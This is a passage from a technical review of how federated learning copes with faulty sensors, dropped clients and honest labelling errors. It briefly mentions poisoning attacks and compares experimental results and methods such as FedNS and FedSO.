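*XFED* (2026) comes closer to a realistic number of clients, with 10,000 in the pool and 100 drawn per round. Its attackers manipulated their updates without coordinating, and the damage grew as their share rose from 1% to 30%. Even the lowest share is a hundred times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), between 4% and 40% of clients were malicious, and each malicious client created at least five fake ones. More fake clients made the attackers' targeted task more successful, while accuracy on the main task fell only modestly.

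None of these three papers reports label flipping by 0.1% of the clients in a large pool, so none contradicts the 2021 result. They do support two of the objections to it, that targeted attacks can succeed even when overall accuracy barely changes and that fake clients can increase an attacker's share of the pool.

### Errors that cost nothing

The 0.1% limit rests on the expense and difficulty of an attack, so it doesn't apply to honest mistakes. If 5% of the labels on every phone in a federation were wrong, there would be 50 times as many wrong labels as if 0.1% of the phones flipped all of theirs, assuming each phone held the same number of labels. A manufacturing fault can also affect a larger share of clients than any attacker could afford to compromise, as with the three million glucose sensors that Abbott had to correct.

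Widespread label errors need not be harmful if they are rare at each client. In one run, Bi and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at each of the 20 organisations, and the effect on accuracy was negligible. But people's mistakes are less evenly spread than these deliberate flips.

Norm bounding does little about such mistakes, but a data cap can help if the careless client is large. In the earlier example of hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans, a cap of 2,000 scans per hospital would reduce the largest hospital's weight from 60% to 40%. It would also leave half of the scans unused, including 1,000 from a hospital that had labelled them correctly.

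## Experiments with faulty sensors and unreliable devices

Experiments on faulty equipment usually corrupt a client's inputs and leave its labels correct. They are far less common than experiments on attacks, and most use random noise or standard image distortions, which resemble only some real sensor failures.

### Blurred photographs at most clients

Li, Funk and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data*, built a large collection of distortions for simulated clients, including added noise, several kinds of blur, changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, fog, snow, elastic warping, spatter and JPEG compression. In some runs they replaced whole images with black squares, random noise or computer-generated pictures but kept the original labels, so a client might hold a black square labelled "dog".

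The main experiment was designed as a worst case. Of the 20 clients, 15 had only distorted images, all at high severity, and the other five had only clean ones. The distortions were the three that harmed the model most: defocus blur, Gaussian blur and changed contrast. Every client took part in all 150 rounds and made five passes over its data in each round.

The table gives accuracy in percent on evenly spread data. "Scoring" refers to FedNS, the defence that Li and colleagues propose. FedNova is a variant of FedAvg that corrects for clients taking different numbers of training steps.

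| Dataset | FedAvg, all clean | FedAvg, 15 distorted | FedAvg with scoring | FedNova, 15 distorted | FedNova with scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 78.6 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.8 | 44.6 | 48.1 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | 87.7 | 54.8 | 63.9 | 55.4 | 80.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 90.6 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 94.7 | 67.4 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 93.3 |
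| Tiny-ImageNet (photographs) | 53.3 | 24.3 | 27.9 | 28.6 | 48.5 |

Under plain averaging, the same distortions reduced performance by 4 points on clothing and 33 on tissue samples. Blur leaves the outline of a shirt visible but removes fine texture, which is probably the main difference between tissue types. Splitting the data unevenly made little difference on CIFAR-10, where performance again fell by about 12 points.

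### How the scoring works

FedNS looks for faulty clients at the start of training:

1. In the first round, each client computes the gradient of the loss for the network's last layer, one small batch at a time, and adds up the absolute values. The result is the gradient norm of that batch.
2. The client reports its norms to the server along with its update.
3. The server sorts the clients into two groups with similar norms, using a standard clustering method called k-means.
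4. It treats the group with the higher norms as clean and the other as noisy.
5. From then on, it multiplies the weights of the clean clients by a larger factor than those of the noisy ones.

The fourth step is based on an observation rather than a proof, but the observation fits the formula for the last layer's gradient, which is the prediction error times the features *h*. A blurred or low-contrast image would tend to produce weaker features and so a smaller gradient. In tests with the better batch sizes, the method sorted all 20 clients correctly on both CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST.

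In the best CIFAR-10 runs, the factors were 2.0 for clean clients and 0.3 for noisy ones, which gives five clean clients 69% of the total weight instead of 25%. Excluding the noisy clients instead of giving them a small weight lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 82.8% on the even split and from 88.3% to 75.3% on the uneven one. The model still learns from blurred pictures with correct labels, especially about classes that few clean clients hold.

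Across the six datasets combined, scoring recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy with FedAvg but nearly four-fifths with FedNova. The gap is odd because the two rules should nearly coincide when all clients have equal amounts of data and take equal numbers of steps. Some of it may come from how the experimenters implemented or tuned the rules, so the FedNova figures are an optimistic estimate of what scoring alone can do.

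The method also has limits that these tests did not cover. K-means always returns two groups, even if every client is healthy, although Li and colleagues found no appreciable harm when the distortions were mild. The server scores each client only once, so it would miss a camera that breaks later. Each client also computes its own norm, which is reasonable if the client is honest and merely has a dirty lens, but a dishonest client could easily report a false value to appear healthy.

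### Dropouts, wrong settings and camera traps

Results were much more reassuring in *Keep It Simple* (Huang, Sohail and colleagues, 2023), which tested FedAvg on two rural tasks with few clients and found that it coped surprisingly well with unreliable ones.

The first task was to recognise weeds in images from an infrared camera on a farm robot. The clients were three sites with about 60,000, 30,000 and 6,000 samples. The federated model reached 96% accuracy, against 99% for a model trained on the pooled data and 70% for the best model trained at one site. Huang and colleagues then made one site at a time drop out at random. When the largest site took part in only a quarter of the rounds, accuracy fell by less than 15%, compared with less than 5% for either of the other two. Failing to receive the global model did more harm than failing to send an update, perhaps because the client kept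 training an outdated model and then uploaded the result.

When healthy clients drop out, wrong labels from the remaining clients can have more influence on the shared model. Suppose faulty clients hold 30% of the examples of a class and take part in every round, while healthy clients hold the rest and take part in a quarter of the rounds. The faulty clients then supply 30 examples for every 17.5 from healthy ones, or 63% of the examples of that class used in training.

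The second task was to identify animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras around Wellington, New Zealand. *Keep It Simple* lists poor hardware as a cause of low-quality data, but it tested wrong labels, not damaged photographs. The measure was AUROC, roughly the chance that a model scores an example in a class higher than one outside it, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. With 15 correctly labelled clients, the model scored about 0.90. It scored 0.86 when seven of them had mislabelled data and 0.88 when those seven were removed. About half of the drop therefore came from losing the seven clients' correct labels, and the other half from training on wrong ones.

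A wrong step size at one client did far more harm. Huang and colleagues used six clients, all with correct labels, and raised one client's step size above the intended 0.0001. The model still worked at values up to 0.004, forty times the intended size. Above that, AUROC never exceeded 0.5, so the model was no better than chance. Norm bounding should help with this kind of fault, since larger steps generally produce larger updates.

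### Why the two studies disagree

The severity of the faults explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues also varied the share of distorted images at their 15 noisy clients. These are the accuracies with FedNova and no scoring, where the clean figures are 90.1% for CIFAR-10 and 64.8% for CIFAR-100:

| Distorted images at each noisy client | CIFAR-10, medium severity | CIFAR-10, high severity | CIFAR-100, medium severity | CIFAR-100, high severity |
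|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0 | 89.0 | 65.5 | 62.7 |
| 80% | 90.0 | 88.9 | 64.2 | 61.0 |
| 100% | 88.0 | 81.5 | 60.9 | 49.5 |

When 80% of the images at the affected clients were badly distorted, or 60% of all training images, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Distorting the remaining 20% at those clients lowered it by another seven points. A client's local model apparently stays usable on sharp images if it trains on even a few of them, but gets worse at them if it trains on none. Li and colleagues did not test shares below 50%, whose effect they call negligible. *FedDebug* (2023), a paper on locating faulty clients, shows a similar pattern with a single faulty client. Global accuracy fell from 73.8% to 71.1% at a noise rate of 0.6, but to 57% as the rate approached one.

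Fewer than half of the camera-trap clients in *Keep It Simple* were faulty, compared with three-quarters in the image study, and its very small step size kept each client close to the global model. Both conditions limited the damage from faults, even though each client had more influence because there were so few. AUROC can also miss damage because it depends only on the order of the model's scores, so a model can become much less confident without losing any AUROC. The effect of faults also depends on the task, as the gap between clothing and tissue samples shows. The reassuring result probably holds for occasional dropouts and moderate faults at a minority of clients, but it is weak evidence about a federation in which most cameras are badly out of focus.

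### Damaged inputs against wrong labels

A direct comparison needs both kinds of error in the same federation. Eslami Abyane, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks*, made one with 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. They ran every configuration ten times. The table shows how many points of accuracy FedAvg lost when half of the clients were affected, averaged over an even split and two uneven ones:

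| What happened at half of the clients | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Strong random noise added to the images | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 75% of the training data deleted | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| 75% of the examples in less common classes deleted | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Copies of one common class added under another's label | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Labels changed at random | 39.0 | 21.3 |

Wrong labels reduced accuracy about seven times as much as noisy images did on both datasets, even though the noise was about as strong as the variation in the image itself and visibly damaged the pictures. Unlike a wrong label, a noisy picture with the right label still moves the weights in roughly the right direction.

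Under the majority argument, the loss should have been much smaller than 39 points, because about half of all labels were still right and the wrong ones were spread over nine classes. Memorisation is a likely cause of the extra loss. Each client took part in about 100 of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 rounds and made five passes over its data each time, so its model had many chances to fit the wrong labels.

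Li and colleagues provide a weaker comparison. FedAvg reached 76.1% accuracy on a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, mistakes included, and 78.6% when 15 clients' images were blurred or changed in contrast. The shares of affected examples differ, so these figures do not show which kind of error is worse. They show only that extreme damage to the inputs can have about as much effect as ordinary labeling errors.

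Copying examples under another class's label hardly affected these two datasets but was the most damaging fault for medical scans. Eslami Abyane and colleagues also used 1,723 brain scans from six real centres, about a third of them from people with Alzheimer's disease. They added copies of scans from one class, equal in number to 75% of that class, under the other label. As they did this at more centres, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 75% to 46%. A model that classified every scan as healthy would score 65.5%, so the copies were probably healthy scans labelled as Alzheimer's.

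The task had only two classes, and the clean model was less than ten points better than calling everyone healthy, so many scans must have been close calls. If half of the centres, holding half of the data, add such copies, the share of "Alzheimer's" labels rises from 34.5% to about 47%, enough to change the prediction for many of those scans. Trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each parameter, held up well while fewer than half of the centres were affected.

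Krum is a robust rule that uses only the update closest to its neighbours in each round. On the same scans, its results varied by 15 points between the best and worst runs, even with no faults. Eslami Abyane and colleagues suggest that this is because the centres used different scanners, so the outcome depended on whose update Krum happened to pick.

### Engines, endoscopes and robots

Experiments with actual sensor readings are less common. Landau, de Pater and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics*, simulated six airlines, each with data from one jet engine. The model used 13 sensors and four operating conditions to predict how many flights an engine had left before it failed. The labels were correct because every engine in the data had run until it failed.

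At two of the six airlines, the experimenters added random noise to every measurement. Its standard deviation was a chosen multiple of that sensor's own. They compared FedAvg with rules that score each airline's model before combining them. The server sends the model to all the airlines, each tests it on its own held-out data, and the median of their errors becomes the score. One rule gives better models more weight and another keeps only the best model in each round. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in flights on three test engines:

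| Noise multiple | FedAvg | Weighted by score | Best model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| 0.1 | 10.2 | 12.9 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 9.5 |

FedAvg remained accurate up to a noise multiple of about 0.5. Even at 1, it did better than the 15.8-flight average of airlines training alone, so most of them would still gain from a federation in which a third of the members had very noisy sensors. Scoring helped only when the noise was strong enough to make the bad models obvious.

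Small differences in the table mean little. The best-model rule did better with heavy noise than FedAvg did with none, which is hard to explain except by chance. As the noise rose from none to the highest level in the table, FedAvg's error more than doubled for one engine, from 6.2 to 13.8 flights, but fell for another, from 13.5 to 11.9.

Hospitals have a comparable problem with cameras. In *FedAgain* (Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues, 2026), 10 to 20 simulated clients learn to identify kidney stones from images, and each client has none, 10%, 30% or 50% of its training images distorted. The server weights client *k* in proportion to

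$$T_k=\frac{1}{E_kD_k+\varepsilon},$$

where $E_k$ is the current global model's loss on the client's own validation images, $D_k$ is the distance between the client's new model and the global one, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A client with a loss of 0.25 and a distance of 0.8 gets about one and a half times the weight of a client with 0.5 and 0.6.

Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues report that this rule outperforms the standard ones. However, like other rules that penalise unusual updates, it would also reduce the influence of a hospital that sees rare stones. The distortions are milder than those in the FedNS experiment, affecting an average of 22.5% of images.

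In *FLARE* (2023), four clients had eight simulated sensors each, and one of the 32 sensors began supplying corrupted images of digits. The fault did not noticeably affect the other clients' sensors. The paper's monitoring method detected the change after 13 seconds on average, compared with 215 seconds for frequent checks at fixed intervals.

*Beyond Easy Clients* (2026) simulates a robot with a failed wheel motor by replacing one client's actions with random values, so that the robot no longer moves as commanded. This resembles a label error, because the training data pair each command with the result of a different movement. With the defective robot in the federation, the paper's own aggregation rule reached a success rate of 75.6%. Plain averaging did worse than both this rule and one that weights clients by the reward they earn.

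### Common faults that these experiments leave out

None of these federated experiments injects a constant bias or a slow drift, although both are common sensor faults. The closest case to a stuck value is in *Synesthesia of Machines (SoM)-Aided Online FDD Precoding via Heterogeneous Multi-Modal Sensing* (2025), a paper on radio links in which different parties hold different measurements of the same scene. When a camera or laser scanner fails, the system keeps using the last available data.

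Most systematic tests of sensor faults have been done outside federated learning. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) injects faults into data on air quality, a wind turbine, electricity transformers and motorway traffic. *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) injects five types of sensor failure into data from wearables. Both studies use centrally trained models, and the faults affect the inputs.

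The survey *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning in Internet of Vehicle Applications* (2025) cites an observation that federated traffic-forecasting studies commonly assume the same sensing conditions everywhere. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) compares nine earlier studies of engines and industrial devices and lists only one, by Landau and colleagues, that tests robust rules against noisy but honest clients.

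The choice of random noise also matters for the engine results, because each airline in that study rescales its readings by its own minimum and maximum. This rescaling would completely remove a constant offset or a wrong gain from the training data, whereas random noise stretches the range and compresses the real signal. Drift would also remain, because it changes the readings over time.

### A drifting sensor that sets the label

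Drift matters most when the sensor also produces the label. Suppose several towns train a shared model to predict from the weather and traffic whether the air will be polluted in the next hour. Each town has one sensor for fine particles, and a reading of 35 micrograms per cubic metre or more produces the label "polluted". One sensor drifts upwards by 1 microgram a month. After six months it reads 6 too high, and a thousand hours of its data might look like this:

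| True level | Hours | Recorded label | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 29 | 710 | Clean | 0 |
| From 29 to just under 35 | 90 | Polluted | 90 |
| 35 or more | 200 | Polluted | 0 |

Only 9% of the labels are wrong, but they include every label for true pollution levels between 29 and 35. In a transition matrix, these errors would appear as 11% of clean hours (90 of 800) labelled "polluted". If the errors fell at random among the clean hours, correct labels would outnumber them at every pollution level and the model would barely be affected. Because they all fall in one band, a model trained only on this town's data would learn to warn at 29 instead of 35. With a downward drift of the same size, it would not warn until the true level reached 41.

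Data from other towns can correct the error. If nine accurate sensors cover the same range of levels, 90% of the labels in the band are right, and the shared model's threshold stays close to 35.

### Faults that many devices share

The correction works only while most sensors are right. Call the alarm threshold *c* and the offset of client *k*'s sensor $o_k$. At a true level *x*, that client records "polluted" if $x+o_k\ge c$. Suppose the clients have equal amounts of similar data, the inputs reveal the true level, and averaging acts like training on the pooled data. The model then learns the majority label at each level, so its threshold becomes

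$$c_{\text{learned}}=c-\operatorname{median}_k(o_k).$$

Five sensors with independent faults might have offsets of +6, −4, +1, −2 and 0. Their median is 0, so the model learns the right threshold although four of the five sensors are wrong. If three of the sensors come from a bad batch and the offsets are +6, +6, +6, −2 and 0, four sensors are still wrong, but the median is 6 and the threshold falls to 29.

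More clients reduce the effect of independent faults. If offsets vary around zero with a standard deviation of 6, the median of 100 sensors will typically be within about 0.75 of zero. If all the sensors also share an additional offset of 6, the median stays near 6 however many clients join. Predicting the pollution level itself gives a similar result, except that a model trained on squared error learns the mean offset, which is 0.2 for the first group of five and 3.2 for the second.

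Sensors can share a fault because of how they were made, as with the single production line behind Abbott's glucose-sensor correction, or because of their surroundings. *Enhancing Air Quality Monitoring* (2025), a review of federated projects, describes a London trial in which readings from two models of consumer sensor agreed poorly with those from a reference sensor. Humidity affected their accuracy, so a damp day could shift the readings of many sensors across a city at once.

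Robust rules may make a shared fault worse. When most clients have the same offset, their updates are similar and the healthy clients look like outliers. Landau and colleagues acknowledge that their median score stops working once more than half of the airlines have noisy data. FedNS identified the faulty clients even when they were 15 of 20, because it assumes that healthy clients have larger gradients, regardless of which group is bigger. But that assumption came from distorted images, and a sensor that mislabels a narrow band of readings might not change the gradients enough to separate the groups.

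Testing the model on the clients' own data would not reveal the problem either, because the test labels come from the same sensors. A model that gives its warning at 29 would score almost perfectly in every town with a sensor from the bad batch. Comparing even a few sensors from each batch with a calibrated reference instrument would reveal a shared offset, which the clients could then subtract before training. The researchers in the London trial proposed continuous recalibration but did not implement it.

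## Experiments with honest labelling errors

To measure the effect of honest labelling errors, researchers have to know which labels are wrong. They can change labels at random in a correctly labelled dataset, or pay people to label it again and keep their mistakes. Random changes are cheap and easy to control. Recorded mistakes are more realistic but exist for only a few datasets. *FedNoisy* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) defines 20 basic settings for such experiments across six datasets. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on synthetic errors, human annotation errors and systematic errors.

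### Synthetic errors

An experimenter has to choose how many labels to corrupt at each client and which classes to replace them with. *FedCorr* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a scheme that later papers adopted. Each client has a probability ρ of being noisy. A noisy client draws a noise level between τ and 1 and gives that share of its examples a random label. With ten classes, a tenth of the random labels are right by chance. If ρ is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the average noise level at a noisy client is 0.75, so about 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 40% of all labels are wrong.

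Xu and colleagues also trained on the correct labels, which shows how much accuracy the errors cost. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round, and reported the best accuracy in any round, averaged over five runs. FedCorr is their own method, which tries to correct the labels during training:

| Noisy clients (ρ) | Lowest noise level (τ) | Wrong labels overall | FedAvg | FedCorr |
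|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 93.1 | 93.8 |
| 40% | 0 | 18% | 89.5 | 94.0 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 27% | 88.3 | 94.2 |
| 60% | 0 | 27% | 86.1 | 92.9 |
| 80% | 0 | 36% | 82.9 | 91.5 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 40% | 81.2 | 92.5 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 54% | 72.0 | 90.6 |

With 18% of the labels wrong, FedAvg lost less than four percentage points of accuracy. With 40% wrong it lost 12, and with 54% wrong it lost 21. The true class was still by far the most common label in every row, so by the majority argument, accuracy on clear pictures should have barely dropped.

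Other designs make the errors less uniform. In *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the noise level rises steadily from zero at the first client to a maximum at the last. In some runs, half the clients have symmetric noise and the other half pair flips. In one *FedRG* setting, a client mislabels examples only as classes it holds, so a clinic that never sees a disease would not diagnose it by mistake.

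*FedNoRo* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses neural networks to imitate human annotators. A separate network is trained on each noisy client's correct labels, and the labels are then corrupted mostly on the images for which that network is least confident. The wrong label is usually a class to which the network assigns a high probability. As with real annotators, more of the errors fall on difficult images, although the images that are difficult for a network may differ from those that are difficult for a person.

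### Labels from paid annotators

For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote was wrong 9% of the time. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, also includes a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, so 40.2% of its labels are wrong. In CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image, and 40.2% of the labels are wrong.

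The two federated studies of human labels described below use the "worst" label set of CIFAR-10N. Human annotators made the mistakes in this set, but its error rate is more than twice that of an ordinary annotator.

The workers often made the same mistakes. All three gave the same label to 60.27% of the images, and all three were right on 59.79%, so they agreed on a wrong label for 240 of the 50,000 images, about 0.5%. If they had erred independently and chosen the wrong class at random, this would have happened for three or four images. In some of the 240 cases, the official label may be the wrong one.

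Most of the confusion was between classes that look alike. Wei and colleagues found that workers mixed up trucks and automobiles in roughly 25–30% of cases and often mistook one animal for another. In CIFAR-100N, the most common label for images of pine trees, shrews and streetcars is wrong. A model that learns the most common label would mislabel a typical streetcar, no matter how many clients took part.

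### Fifteen methods with 40% of labels wrong

Peng and colleagues compared fifteen existing methods with their own, FedSO (Federated Second Opinion). All twenty clients took part in every round, and each class was split unevenly among them (α = 0.5). In the synthetic runs, 40% of each client's labels were wrong, and the pattern ranged from pair flips at some clients to symmetric noise at others.

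The runs with human labelling errors used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Peng and colleagues divided the images among the clients without regard to who had labelled them, so these runs include human errors but do not reflect the labelling habits of particular sites.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the last ten rounds and three runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, synthetic | CIFAR-100, synthetic | CIFAR-10N, human | CIFAR-100N, human |
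|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 72.8 | 40.7 | 69.1 | 50.9 |
| FedLTF | 47.5 | 21.8 | 60.9 | 23.4 |
| FedEFC | 66.1 | 35.8 | 62.0 | 46.8 |
| FedNoRo | 66.9 | 42.5 | 65.5 | 51.5 |
| FedCorr | 76.0 | 51.8 | 72.8 | 54.7 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 81.8 | 54.6 | 79.5 | 54.0 |
| FedRG | 83.7 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 58.6 |
| FedSO | 87.8 | 68.0 | 83.5 | 61.4 |

The study has no run with correct labels. Xu and colleagues measured 93.1% on CIFAR-10 and 72.4% on CIFAR-100, but these figures are only a rough guide to accuracy with correct labels, because their data were evenly spread and they reported the best round. When FedAvg started from the same pretrained network as FedSO, it reached 71.6% on CIFAR-10, 16 points less than FedSO achieved with the same labels. The wrong labels therefore lowered FedAvg's accuracy by at least 16 points, and at least that much of the loss was avoidable.

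Several methods designed to handle wrong labels did worse than FedAvg, which does nothing about them. On CIFAR-10 with synthetic label errors, these were FedNoRo, FedEFC (which estimates a transition matrix and adjusts the loss) and FedLTF (which pretrains without labels and then fine-tunes). On CIFAR-10N, four of the fifteen methods did clearly worse than FedAvg.

Some methods failed because their assumptions did not fit the benchmark. FedNed flags clients with extremely noisy labels, but all the clients here had the same error rate, so it flagged none and ran as plain FedAvg. Confident Learning discards suspicious labels, and on CIFAR-100 it kept only 30% of the labels although 60% were correct. Peng and colleagues kept each method's original settings, which may not suit these conditions, so more tuning could change the ranking.

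Symmetric cross-entropy, one of the simplest methods, beat nearly all the specialised ones. It changes only the loss function, multiplying each example's usual gradient by about $0.1+9.2p$, where *p* is the predicted probability of the recorded label. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 for a correctly labelled dog, and "cat" a probability of 0.01 for a dog mislabelled as a cat. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient for the labelled class's weights has a magnitude of 0.3 times the features for the correct label and 0.99 times for the wrong one, over three times as much. The extra factor changes these multipliers to 2.0 and 0.19, so the wrong label has only about a tenth as much effect as the correct one.

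### Memorisation

That protection weakens when the model begins to memorise a wrong label, because *p* for that label rises. Early in training, a network mostly learns features that many images of a class share. Later it also fits individual images that don't follow the pattern, including mislabelled ones. In Peng and colleagues' test, FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 80.3% and then fell to 72.8%.

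Stopping near the peak would have avoided most of that fall, but finding the peak requires correctly labelled test images, which a working federation may not have. Studies that report results from the best round, as Xu and colleagues do, therefore overstate how well methods that peak early would perform in use.

Peng and colleagues measured memorisation with two models, each trained on half of every client's data. They compared how often a model predicted the wrong label for images it had trained on and for images it had not:

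| Dataset | Wrong labels predicted after training on them | Wrong labels predicted without training on them |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, synthetic | 36.3% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, synthetic | 59.2% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, human | 64.2% | 13.0% |
| CIFAR-100N, human | 68.1% | 12.4% |

Most of the gap between the columns comes from memorisation. On CIFAR-100, a model predicted an image's wrong label more than half the time if it had trained on that label, and almost never if it hadn't.

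Symmetric cross-entropy reduced the memorisation of wrong labels but did not prevent it. On CIFAR-100, a model trained with this loss and equal weight on every label had memorised 41.1% of the wrong labels by round 250. Memorisation also makes the errors harder to find afterwards, because a model that has fitted a wrong label predicts that label with high confidence.

### Mistakes that many clients share

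Averaging works well against these synthetic errors because each client has its own rule, so few clients make the same mistake. Human errors are harder to average out because people at many clients will mistake trucks for automobiles, so adding clients adds more examples of the same mistake. This probably explains much of why models predicted about 13% of the wrong human labels without training on them.

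A controlled test by Peng and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept the same mislabelled images at the same clients and changed only the wrong classes, which the clients now drew from a shared list. On CIFAR-10, the share of wrong labels that the models predicted without training on them rose from 4.7% to 11.2%, close to the figure for human labels. The accuracy of a model trained with symmetric cross-entropy fell by about two points. The test was run only once.

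On CIFAR-100, the same change raised the share only from 0.6% to 0.7%. Most clients spread their errors over many classes, so a shared list made little difference. The test therefore can't explain the 12.4% on CIFAR-100N. Difficult images may explain some of it, since even a model trained only on correct labels would mistake some blurry images of boys for girls.

### How FedSO weighs a label

FedSO estimates the probability that each label is right and gives the label that much weight in training:

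1. The clients jointly train an image network without labels. All later models start from it.
2. Each client splits its data into two halves. One model, called a teacher, trains with FedAvg on the first half of every client's data, and a second teacher trains on the other halves.
3. Each client runs its images through the teacher that did not train on their labels. The prediction is the "second opinion".
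4. The client estimates its own class mix and transition matrix from these predictions and its recorded labels. It alternates between estimating the true class of each image and recounting which labels each class received, until the figures settle.
5. The client uses Bayes' rule to calculate its trust in each label, meaning the probability that the label is right.
6. The clients train the final model, called the student, with FedAvg and symmetric cross-entropy. They keep every original label and multiply its loss by the trust.

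For an image *x* with recorded label *j* at client *k*, step 5 uses

$$P(\text{true class}=c\mid x,j,k)\;\propto\;\frac{q(c\mid x)}{m(c)}\;\pi_k(c)\;T_k(j\mid c).$$

Here $q(c\mid x)$ is the teacher's predicted probability of class *c*, and $m(c)$ is its average prediction for that class. The client's class mix is $\pi_k$ and its transition matrix is $T_k$. The client scales the results for all classes to add up to 1, then takes the value for $c=j$ as its trust. The labels, the matrix and the individual trust values stay on the client.

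### The same label at two clients

Suppose there are 100 classes, and two clients each mislabel 40% of their images. Both have an average class mix, so $\pi_k$ and *m* cancel. Each has an image labelled "cat", and the teacher gives that image a probability of 0.05 for cat and 0.95 for dog. The first client's errors are spread evenly over the other 99 classes, while the second client's are concentrated, so that every mislabelled dog is labelled "cat".

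| Client | It is a cat, labelled "cat" | It is a dog, labelled "cat" | Trust in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030 | 0.95 × 0.4/99 = 0.0038 | 0.030/0.0338 = 0.89 |
| Concentrated errors | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030 | 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 | 0.030/0.41 = 0.07 |

At the client with scattered errors, only about one dog in 250 is labelled "cat", so the example is more likely to be an unusual-looking cat than a mislabelled dog, even though the teacher leans strongly towards dog. At the other client, 40% of dogs are labelled "cat", so the teacher is probably right. If that client instead gave all its mislabelled dogs the label "horse", no dog there would be labelled "cat", and trust in the "cat" label would be close to 1.

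The trust also depends on the number of classes. With ten classes, the client with scattered errors would label one in 23 dogs as "cat", and the trust would be only 0.42.

The calculation works only if the teacher has not trained on the label. A teacher that has memorised the wrong label "cat" might give it a probability of 0.9, and Bayes' rule would then raise the trust at the first client to nearly 1. Peng and colleagues tested this by changing which teacher judged each label, and whether the client used the prediction directly as trust or applied Bayes' rule. These are the student's accuracies:

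| Teacher | CIFAR-10, prediction only | CIFAR-10, Bayes' rule | CIFAR-100, prediction only | CIFAR-100, Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the label | 86.2 | 85.5 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| Did not train on the label | 85.8 | 87.8 | 61.4 | 68.0 |

With the wrong teacher, Bayes' rule lowered accuracy because it gave 97% of the wrong CIFAR-100 labels a trust above one half. With the right teacher but no Bayes' rule, 71% of the correct CIFAR-100 labels had a trust below one half. The student trained this way memorised only 1.2% of the wrong labels but learned only 73% of the correct ones, whereas the full method memorised 5.5% and learned 95%.

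### Where FedSO gains less

Part of FedSO's lead comes from its pretraining. INCV, an older method, also judges labels with models trained on the other half of the data, but discards the doubtful ones. It scored 72.9% on CIFAR-10 from its usual random start and 86.2% from FedSO's pretrained network, only 1.6 points behind FedSO. When Peng and colleagues retested other methods from the pretrained network on CIFAR-100, FedSO still led by at least 3.5 points. FedSO also needs more rounds of communication, 100 for pretraining and 120 for training the teachers, although training the teachers for 40 rounds in total worked just as well.

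The trust values were less accurate on human errors than on synthetic ones. A randomly chosen correct label had higher trust than a randomly chosen wrong one 96.5% of the time on CIFAR-100 with synthetic errors, but 88.9% of the time on CIFAR-100N. The formula assumes errors depend only on the true class, whereas people make more errors on difficult images. The estimation step also assumes a client labels every class correctly at least half the time, which is false for 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100N. A prediction from the image also cannot distinguish a mistake from a local convention, such as one hospital's rule for borderline shadows.

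Rare classes may also fare worse. On brain scans with five types of bleeding and 40% synthetic errors, FedSO raised average recall from FedAvg's 26.7% to 49.3%, but its recall for the rarest type was only 5.2%, compared with 9.6% for the strongest rival. One reason could be its use of the client's class mix, which lowers the trust placed in any label that is unusual at that client. On CIFAR-100, FedSO rejected 32.5% of the correct labels in classes that a client recorded unusually rarely, compared with 14.3% when all clients used the same class mix.

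### FedCorr, FedNoRo and FedRG

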